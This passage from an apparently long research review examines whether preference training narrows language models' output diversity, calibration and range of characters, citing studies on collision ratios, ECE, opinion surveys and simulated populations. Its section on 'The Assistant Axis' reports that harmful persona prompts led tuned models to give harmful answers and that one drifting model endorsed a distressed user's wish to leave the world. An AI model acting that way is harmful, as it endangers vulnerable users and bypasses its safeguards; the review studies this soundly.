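West and Potts also used games such as rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time gives an opponent nothing to exploit. If a player chooses rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%. They found that tuned models became almost completely predictable in some game states, and that base models consistently did better across their tasks.

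The third kind of task was creative writing, where tuned models tended to write pleasant but less original text. Among the models tested, those with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. A developer who tracks only those benchmarks could therefore make a model more predictable without noticing, although the correlation doesn't show that improving one ability weakens the other.

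### Different models with similar answers

Switching from one repetitive model to another helps only if the two are repetitive in different ways. Jiang and colleagues studied the sameness of language models' responses to open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper as showing that tuned models give highly uniform outputs across a wide range of model families and sizes.

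Olmo 3's training suggests one possible reason. If several companies fine-tune their models on responses from the same few teacher models, their models may all reproduce the teachers' patterns. Similar pretraining text and similar preferences among raters could have the same effect, and researchers can't separate these causes by comparing finished models.

### More good answers, less variety among them

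Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. As Karouzos and colleagues summarize it, preference-tuned models keep more diversity than others when diversity is measured among good outputs.

The two findings are compatible because "variety among good outputs" can mean either how often two good responses differ or how many distinct good responses there are. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each give 16 responses. The base model gives 4 good ones, all different, and the tuned model gives 15 good ones, of which only 6 are distinct. Two good responses picked at random from the base model always differ, while two from the tuned model may be the same. But the tuned model still gives more distinct good responses, 6 compared with 4.

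HumanEval shows how large this effect can be. With 16 attempts, the base Olmo 3 model found at least one working program for 14% of the problems, while the final Instruct model did so for 98%. The base model therefore had no variety of working programs on most of the problems. On GSM8K, by contrast, the base model had more variety even as an effective number, despite giving fewer correct answers. It averaged 1.7 effective answers among about 8.5 correct ones, while the Think model averaged 1.3 among about 15.

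### Models that vary too much

All of these comparisons treat the base model as the standard, or at least as the starting point. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people instead. They measure how often two independent responses to the same prompt match, which they call the collision probability. If people choose among three survey answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two of them agree with probability

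$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38.$$

If a model gives the same answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, two of its answers chosen at random match with probability 0.665. Dividing this by the 0.38 for people gives a ratio of 1.75. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on people's answers. After about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

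Fine-tuning on too few examples could reduce variety further. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22, which left it with less than half of its original variety. One reason this can happen is that small samples vary by chance. If the correct split between two options is 50–50, one small sample might produce a model that splits 60–40 and another might produce one that splits 40–60. The average of the two is correct, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

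With enough data, this error must shrink. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. That divergence is the excess log loss that SFT reduces. If it is 0.01 nats, the gap is at most 0.1. SFT therefore does not inherently reduce variety, given enough examples with the right spread.

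On programming problems, both Gemma models' programs were less varied than people's accepted solutions and both Qwen models' programs were more varied, with ratios initially between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. But the human solutions had passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from wrong programs, as it did in the base Olmo 3 model.

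These results don't contradict the evidence that preference training reduces variety, because Skobelev and colleagues started with post-trained models and didn't test the base versions. They do show that tuned models' responses are not always less varied than people's, and that ordinary fine-tuning can correct the error when a developer has thousands of suitable human responses, though nobody has such a collection for most open-ended requests.

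### Models without a public base version

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the base versions of their flagship models. An outsider can ask one of these models the same question a hundred times and show that its answers are alike, but can't find out how varied the answers would have been before post-training. The sameness might come from the pretraining text, the SFT examples, the preference data or hidden instructions the company adds to each conversation. Comparing the model with another company's base model would repeat the problem with davinci, which wasn't the model OpenAI had started from.

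Researchers also often have incomplete access to the finished model. If an API doesn't return the probability of every token, they have to estimate the distribution from samples, and measuring rare answers takes a very large number of samples. A company can also fix the temperature, or update the model between tests. When a model reasons before it answers, the spread of its final answers depends on every line of reasoning it could have followed, so that spread can't be measured from the probabilities in a single run.

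When the base model is unavailable, people's responses can serve as the baseline for some purposes. A researcher could use Skobelev and colleagues' ratio to check, from samples alone, whether a closed model's answers to survey questions vary less than the public's. For many users this comparison is more relevant, but it can't identify which training stage caused the narrowing.

The percentages from Olmo 3 also may not apply to much larger models. Karouzos and colleagues tested only one size, and they cite Guo, Shang and Clavel's *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2025) as finding that larger models are often less diverse than smaller ones. Without the base versions, we can't tell whether a flagship model scores low because post-training removed more variety or because the model had less to begin with.

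## Does preference training make models overconfident?

A model that gives the same answer in nearly every sample behaves as if it were certain. Researchers check whether that certainty is justified by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so

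$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200} \times 0.20 + \tfrac{100}{200} \times 0 = 0.10.$$

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores aren't useful. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Definitions of ECE also vary (Tian and colleagues describe theirs as averaging the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy), so values from different studies often can't be compared.

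### What "overconfident" can mean

People call a tuned model overconfident for three reasons. It may be too sure of its factual answers, as in the example above. It may concentrate its probability on a few answers when the choice should be random or a matter of taste, as text-davinci-002 did with the number 97. Or it may write in an assured tone. These don't always occur together. For example, text-davinci-002's reply about bugs was noncommittal in tone, yet the model often gave its tokens probabilities above 99%.

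janus's 2022 post was mainly about sharp distributions. With dice, a sharp distribution is also poor calibration in the strict sense, because a model that gives a six a probability of 73% will see some other number five times out of six. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that models of its time were uncalibrated even in simple settings of this kind. If the choice is a matter of taste, such as the subject of a poem, no answer is right and calibration doesn't apply.

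Preference training can also affect how confident a model sounds, separately from how well calibrated it is. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how often people relied on an answer with the score it got from OpenAssistant's reward model. People relied on plain answers 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones less than 10%. The reward model's scores were 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Training a language model against that reward model would therefore teach it to leave out hedges, whether or not its answers were likely to be right. Language models also still favored emphatic wording over hedges at the maximum temperature, so a change that improves a model's calibration may not change its tone.

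### Multiple-choice tests before and after tuning

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, July 2022) reported poor calibration in an RLHF model four months before janus's post, though it mainly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model questions with lettered options and took the probability it assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. Without the letters, a model could split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

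In this format, the largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated, and even the largest one chose that option too rarely.

In a quick additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, which didn't surprise them because reinforcement learning "tends to collapse language model predictions towards behaviors that receive the most reward". The general idea, and even the word "collapse", was in print before November 2022. However, sampling at a single temperature, 2.5, largely repaired the model's calibration on three different tests. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration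 in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a similar comparison on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. OpenAI plotted the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the four options against how often options with that probability were right. The two generally matched before post-training, but calibration was significantly worse afterwards. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the decline RLHF caused.

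According to the same report, RLHF greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A tuned model can therefore give more true answers while its confidence becomes a less reliable guide to which ones are true.

Calibration can also differ greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that 93% of the answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The two models differ in much more than their tuning, so this gap can't be attributed to preference training.

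### Why one temperature can repair a multiple-choice test

Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature mostly corrected a preference-trained model's overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. When janus raised the temperature to get more varied text, the samples turned to nonsense before they became more varied. The results differ largely because the first test scored the probabilities of a few fixed answers, while the second required the model to generate whole passages.

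Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and tuning raises each one to the power 2.5. After rescaling, they become 91%, 6%, 3% and 0.2%. Applying a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities. This change in temperature lowers the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because the most likely option stays the same.

A multiple-choice test also counts only the listed options. In the earlier example, the model gives 99% to one answer, 0.9% to another and 0.1% spread over a thousand nonsense tokens. If only the two answers count, a temperature of 2.5 changes their shares to 87% and 13%. In free text the nonsense tokens count too, and at this temperature they get 78% of the probability. Free text also carries this risk at every token, whereas a multiple-choice answer needs only one token.

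Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At a temperature of 1, the model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. At 1.4, one story broke down into invented words and fragments of code halfway through the second sentence.

The repair also assumes that tuning only sharpened the base model's probabilities, which wasn't true when text-davinci-002 picked random integers. Kadavath and colleagues mention that Anthropic's RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature on tests of gender bias, which does fit the assumption.

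*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes two uses of temperature. Researchers can fit it to questions with known answers to correct a model's confidence, or users can raise it by hand in the hope of getting more varied text. The paper cites evidence that temperature correlates only very weakly with creativity. A single temperature also can't correct confidence errors that differ from prompt to prompt, so *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) proposes a more flexible correction and finds it most useful for models that have gone through RLHF.

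Raising the temperature helps somewhat with sharp distributions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured how far a Qwen3 model's output distribution was from the one the prompt called for, with zero meaning a perfect match. The table compares a higher temperature with two kinds of fine-tuning, both tested at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 | After fine-tuning |
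| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.322 | 0.252 | 0.140 and 0.120 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.097 and 0.116 |

A temperature of 5 lowered the larger model's error to 0.151, which was still worse than either fine-tuned version. Much of the error therefore had some cause besides excess sharpness, but further training could reduce it.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. Tian and colleagues compared two ways to estimate confidence without them on five tuned models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They either asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, or asked the model to state the probability that its answer was right. In some tests, the model first had to list several guesses, with a probability for each.

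The table gives the calibration error on 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Model | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

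On SciQ, most of the improvement came from considering alternative answers. When the two Claude models gave only one guess, their stated confidence was less well calibrated than confidence measured by agreement among samples. On TriviaQA, stating confidence in a single guess cut ChatGPT's calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068. On TruthfulQA, all five models remained poorly calibrated, with errors of about 0.2 or more even after four guesses. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve the stated confidence.

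Estimating confidence from agreement among samples may make a collapsed model look especially poorly calibrated. If all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 100%, and temperature scaling leaves it there. On SciQ, a fitted temperature reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.219 to 0.165 when confidence was estimated from samples, but from 0.201 to 0.084 when the model gave one guess and stated its confidence in it.

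Better calibration didn't always make it easier to tell good answers from bad ones. Tian and colleagues also scored how accurate each model was when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.865 when confidence was measured by agreement among ten sampled answers, and 0.793 when the model stated a single probability. Part of the gap may come from better answers, since the most common of ten answers is often more accurate than a single answer. Still, a user deciding which of Llama's answers to trust would have done better relying on agreement among samples than on the stated probability.

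The comparison doesn't include base versions of most of these models, so it can't show how RLHF changed their stated confidence. It does include one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally made that model's token probabilities less calibrated.

### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice tests are of little use for measuring overconfidence in free text, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied this case in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group had the correct answer.

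Base models turned out to be well calibrated in this sense, although nobody trains them for it. To see why, imagine a base model that puts 70% of its probability on phrasings of one answer for a certain kind of question, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model could lower its loss by making all of those phrasings less likely, until together they had 60%. The saving is

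$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining rarely misses an improvement that is easy to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they prove only weaker versions of it.

The adjustment is easier to learn when the model can predict its answer before it writes anything. To make "Paris" less likely overall, the model has to change the probability of its first token, so it needs to predict in advance how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is simple for a capital city, but when a problem takes a page of working, the model usually can't predict its answer until it has done the working.

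The theory gives a reason to expect calibration from models trained with log loss that answer directly, but no reason to expect it from models trained with RLHF or DPO, or from models that reason before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after written reasoning.

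Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration depended on model size, but they were testing multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues isolated the effect of training stage by testing Mistral-7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

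Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer to a GSM8K problem was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than that accuracy warranted. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Post-training therefore does not always make models overconfident when they reason before answering. The newest models in the comparison, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, date from 2025, so later flagship models may behave differently.

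Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. The add-on had to give, immediately after a GSM8K question, the same distribution of answers that the model would reach by responding as usual. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on failed when the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

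But log loss doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model is calibrated. FeedME, the method used to train text-davinci-002, also used log loss, and the model still favoured 97. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies what a model knew before fine-tuning as one possible source of poor calibration.

### Does reward training have to cause overconfidence?

The usual reward causes it even when the reward contains no mistakes. Suppose that a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and that answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. The base model is calibrated, so it gives A 60% of the time. Developers then train it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the odds of A are

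$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{(0.6 - 0.4)/\beta}.$$

With a β of 1, the model gives A 65% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it gives A 92% of the time, but A is still right for only 60% of the questions. The model has learned to give its best guess more consistently, so it is overconfident when its confidence is measured from repeated samples.

Calibration depends partly on how much weight preference training gives to entropy. In Slocum and colleagues' tests on MMLU and TruthfulQA, the DPO model was less calibrated than the SFT model it started from. With their method, Soft Preference Learning, giving entropy more weight improved calibration until it was better than the SFT model's, and accuracy was similar to the DPO model's or slightly higher.

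This result is less independent of the others than it looks. For a one-token answer, a temperature on whole responses is the same as an ordinary temperature, so at the optimum the method builds Kadavath and colleagues' temperature correction into training. The DPO model was also trained with nearly the same recipe as Zephyr, the Mistral-7B-based model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, so the two studies together provide little more evidence about DPO in general than either alone.

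Slocum and colleagues also prove that with an entropy weight of 1, the model's outputs match the raters' preferences, apart from the influence of the starting model. This calibrates the model to opinion, so if 80% of raters preferred a common misconception, the model would repeat it 80% of the time.

Developers could also reward honesty about confidence directly. Suppose that a model gives an answer and states a probability c that it is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between c and that result. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

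$$p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right].$$

The bracket is the expected Brier score, another proper scoring rule, and it is smallest when c equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. When c equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Overconfidence therefore results from particular, though very common, rewards and penalties, not from reward training as such.

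Other methods correct the model's confidence after training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to do this, without changing the tuned model's parameters. If a company keeps its base model private, only the company could use this method.

Better calibration would not necessarily bring back varied outputs. A model trained with the Brier reward could give the same answer in all 100 samples and correctly state each time that it has a 70% chance of being right. That would be good calibration on a question of fact, but the same training would give the model no reason to choose evenly when asked for a random number.

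## Does the range of characters and viewpoints narrow too?

Simulator theory is about the characters a model can produce, so the version of the mode-collapse claim closest to it is that training reduces many possible characters to one. Scott Alexander wrote in January 2023 that he used to think ChatGPT had stopped being a simulator and become something that answers questions or carries out tasks. He now saw it as a simulator that "only ever simulates one character", a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He argued that ChatGPT would claim to be Darth Vader if OpenAI had rewarded it for doing so.

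Similar wording across samples doesn't prove that the range of characters and viewpoints has narrowed. A novelist with a few favourite phrases can still write characters with opposing views, and one character can make the same point in many different ways. The evidence would have to show less variety among narrators, opinions or simulated people. It also matters whether anyone has asked the model for a different character. A model might present the same assistant by default and still play a pirate convincingly on request, in which case it would be wrong to say that it "only ever" plays one character.

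### Narrators

In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) asked three OpenAI models to write stories as different kinds of authors. The prompts varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, the audience, and the type of story. Each of these six features had three settings, and each request was phrased in two ways, so each model wrote 1,458 stories, or 4,374 in total. Hamilton then sorted the stories into topics using BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar vocabulary.

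Most stories by the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, didn't fit any coherent topic. gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, produced many recognizable topics, including one about Kofi, a tree and a village. The program forms a topic only when several stories share vocabulary, so these topics indicate repetition. Characters called Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing whichever author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to write as different authors.

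Hamilton's study didn't include a base model, and its results don't point to RLHF in particular. text-davinci-003 had also gone through RLHF but was less repetitive, so the change may have come from the later training for conversation. Each model also wrote only one story per prompt, so Hamilton couldn't check whether stories by different authors differed more than stories by the same author. Stories that share a character, such as Kofi, could also have quite different narrators.

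Later models still repeat characters. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) gives an example of a story in which Elias has kept a lighthouse for forty years, and looks for the source of such repetition in the training text.

### Opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. They treated the probabilities a model assigned to the options as its distribution of opinion, then compared that distribution with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups.

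Their score counts how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N ordered options,

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance moved}}{N - 1},$$

so identical distributions score 1. Suppose that people choose four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that always picks the most popular option scores 0.67, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.83. A model can therefore score badly because its answers are too concentrated, even if it has found the majority view.

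The table gives the average scores for five political groups.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

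The two base models matched moderates best, and the two tuned models matched liberals best. But the tuned models matched every group, including liberals, less well than davinci did. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers towards the most common one, text-davinci-003 closely resembled liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of liberals would. Amplifying small majorities among raters would have this effect.

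This is good evidence of a narrower range of opinions, but those opinions don't form one consistent character. Santurkar and colleagues also measured how often the group a model matched best overall was the group it matched best on a particular topic. The figures were nearly the same for davinci (0.562) and text-davinci-003 (0.575). On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives.

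The researchers then told the models which of 22 groups to imitate on 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the requested group's, but by about the same amount for every group, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

The base models' higher scores don't show that they could faithfully imitate a range of Americans. ada, the smallest OpenAI base model, had the highest score of all nine models for every group in the table, yet it was the exception that didn't improve when the prompt specified whom to imitate. It may have scored well simply because its answers were spread out. The comparison also uses davinci as the base model, although the two tuned models weren't trained from it. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models.

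### Simulated people

Varied answers can come from different people or from one undecided person. If 150 people each name a colour for the word "fame" twice, each person might have a favourite colour and name it both times, or everyone might pick at random from the same set of colours. Both cases could produce the same overall mix of answers, but the people differ from one another only in the first.

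In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used a measure that separates these cases. The score is the absolute difference between the distance separating one person's two colours and the average distance between different people's colours, divided by √2. Distances of 10 and 40 give a score of about 21, while two distances of 40 give zero. Real people averaged 15.82 over 199 words.

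Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters. In each pair, one model had preference training that the other lacked. To simulate different people, they either raised the temperature or began the prompt with a description of someone's race, gender, home town, age and occupation. All the models scored far below real people. Preference training lowered the score by 0.495 on average, with some exceptions among the Gemma models. If that drop is in the same units as the human score, it is only about 3% of the human score, so preference training would explain little of the gap between models and people.

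Their second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a population had more than one concept of each word. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for language models by 0.079, and these models generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

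Murthy and colleagues also replaced the descriptions of people with unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, some with the words scrambled. These sentences added more variety than the descriptions did, so much of the variety that prompts produce may come from unusual text rather than from the model simulating a different person. Nearly all the models without preference training had been through instruction tuning, and the one true base model gave too many invalid answers to be usable, so the study can't show how much variety instruction tuning removed.

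Newer models have the same difficulty with simulated populations. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people. Most of the simulated populations clustered, and adding more invented people barely widened their range. The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. Invented people assigned high and low levels of a trait ended up more than six standard deviations apart, whereas psychologists call a difference of two "huge".

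These models could still play different characters, but they played them as caricatures. Further training for role-play didn't solve the problem. One Llama model trained on literary characters chose the neutral answer 84% of the time on the personality questionnaire, although it used the widest range of answers on moral questions. Xiao and colleagues note that every model they started from was already post-trained, so their results don't measure what post-training did to the base models. More detailed descriptions may not help either, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that they made simulated people more alike.

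### Predicting how a population will answer

A model can also predict how a group of people will answer without role-playing any of its members. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on this task, using 20 datasets of human answers covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0 on average.

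Concentrated predictions can both raise and lower the score. Suppose a dataset has two yes-or-no questions, one that splits people 95–5 and one that splits them 55–45. A 50–50 guess has an average error of 0.25, so the score is 100 × (1 − d/0.25), where d is the difference between the predicted and actual share of yes answers.

| People's answers | Model predicts 99–1 | Model predicts 50–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
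| 95–5 | 84 | −80 |
| 55–45 | −76 | 80 |

Hu and colleagues found this pattern in 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means every answer is equally common. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24. On questions with more disagreement than that, the post-trained models did worse than their base versions.

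Post-training still helped overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making their predictions less spread out. The best post-trained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, compared with 15.90 for the best base model. The base models' advantage on divisive questions may also come partly from vague predictions, since a model that always predicts 50–50 does well on them without any information about people.

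Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, a method that gave those models better results. A post-trained model can therefore score well by knowing that people disagree, even if its own answers hardly vary.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compares asking a model to state how a population would divide over a question with asking it to answer separately as many members of that population. The separate answers collapsed in 85% of cases. In a test with GLM-5.2, about 42% of the probability would have had to move to make the two distributions match. So a model may be able to describe views that it rarely expresses when it plays individuals.

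Some viewpoints may be particularly hard for post-trained models to predict. Even the best models in *SimBench* often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about Machiavellian traits and conspiracy beliefs. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training inhibits such perspectives, but their per-dataset results cover only the five best models, all post-trained, so they can't confirm this.

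### The assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent characters internally. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then looked for the main ways these averages differed.

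In all three models, characters differed most along a dimension running from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as analysts and reviewers. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end. On the other main dimensions, it was well inside the range. The researchers call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

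The assistant seems to have grown out of characters that the base model already had. When Lu and colleagues fed the tuned Gemma model's responses to its base version, they found nearly identical dimensions in both versions. They also pushed the activations of two base models towards the assistant end while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". This led the models to describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The results fit Alexander's idea that training selects a character for the simulator to play.

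The other characters seem to remain available after tuning. When prompts assigned a harmful persona, the tuned models gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. The models also left the default assistant character without being told to. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant.

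Models also drift back to the assistant character. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information, but ordinary requests for explanations gradually returned its activations to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the samples. This resembles the attractors that janus described, except that the model returned to a character instead of an ending. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) report that assigned characters similarly faded over long conversations, and the responses became more like the model's usual ones.

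*The Assistant Axis* therefore suggests that the model favours one character while many others remain. Two other papers are consistent with this. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that training changes the effects of some assigned traits more than others, but the effects generally keep their direction. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) tried to bring out particular personas by removing parts of the network. In a test of wealth-seeking behaviour, this worked at least as well in a tuned Llama 2 model as in its base version.

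But the method behind the axis can't show that a tuned model can still play every character. Lu and colleagues kept a role only if the tuned model had played it adequately at least ten times, so a character it could no longer play would have dropped out of the analysis. An average over 1,200 responses also hides how much a character's responses vary. A model could represent a ghost and a consultant differently and still tell the same story every time it plays the ghost. None of the three models was a reasoning model or among the most capable available.

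### A stable character on purpose

One could reply to Alexander that the training is meant to produce a single default character. Lu and colleagues want to tie models more firmly to that character, and some of their conversations show why. As Llama drifted away from the assistant character, it endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers kept its activations within the assistant's normal range, it treated the wish as a sign of danger and suggested that the user seek support from other people. On harmful persona prompts, the same method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on the benchmarks they used.

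That is a reason for a model to keep the same principles in every conversation, but not to name a heroine Amara whoever is supposed to be telling the story, or to give the same answer for hundreds of simulated voters. There, the user has asked for another voice and the developer has no evident reason to withhold it, so the narrowing looks like a side effect. It is less clear whether the same is true of political opinions. A developer may reasonably not want a model to express views in the same proportions as the public, and Santurkar and colleagues say that an exact match may not be desirable. But few developers would set out to build a model that approves of a president 99% of the time.

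Personal advice is another mixed case, because a model can keep a stable character and still vary its approach. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared replies to 1,280 situations that people described on Reddit. They sorted the replies into five personas, where a persona is the stance of a single reply rather than a lasting identity. A "Healer" comforts the person and respects their ability to decide, while a "Stoic" challenges them constructively. The other three give neutral practical help, comfort that avoids the problem, or harsh, unconstructive criticism.

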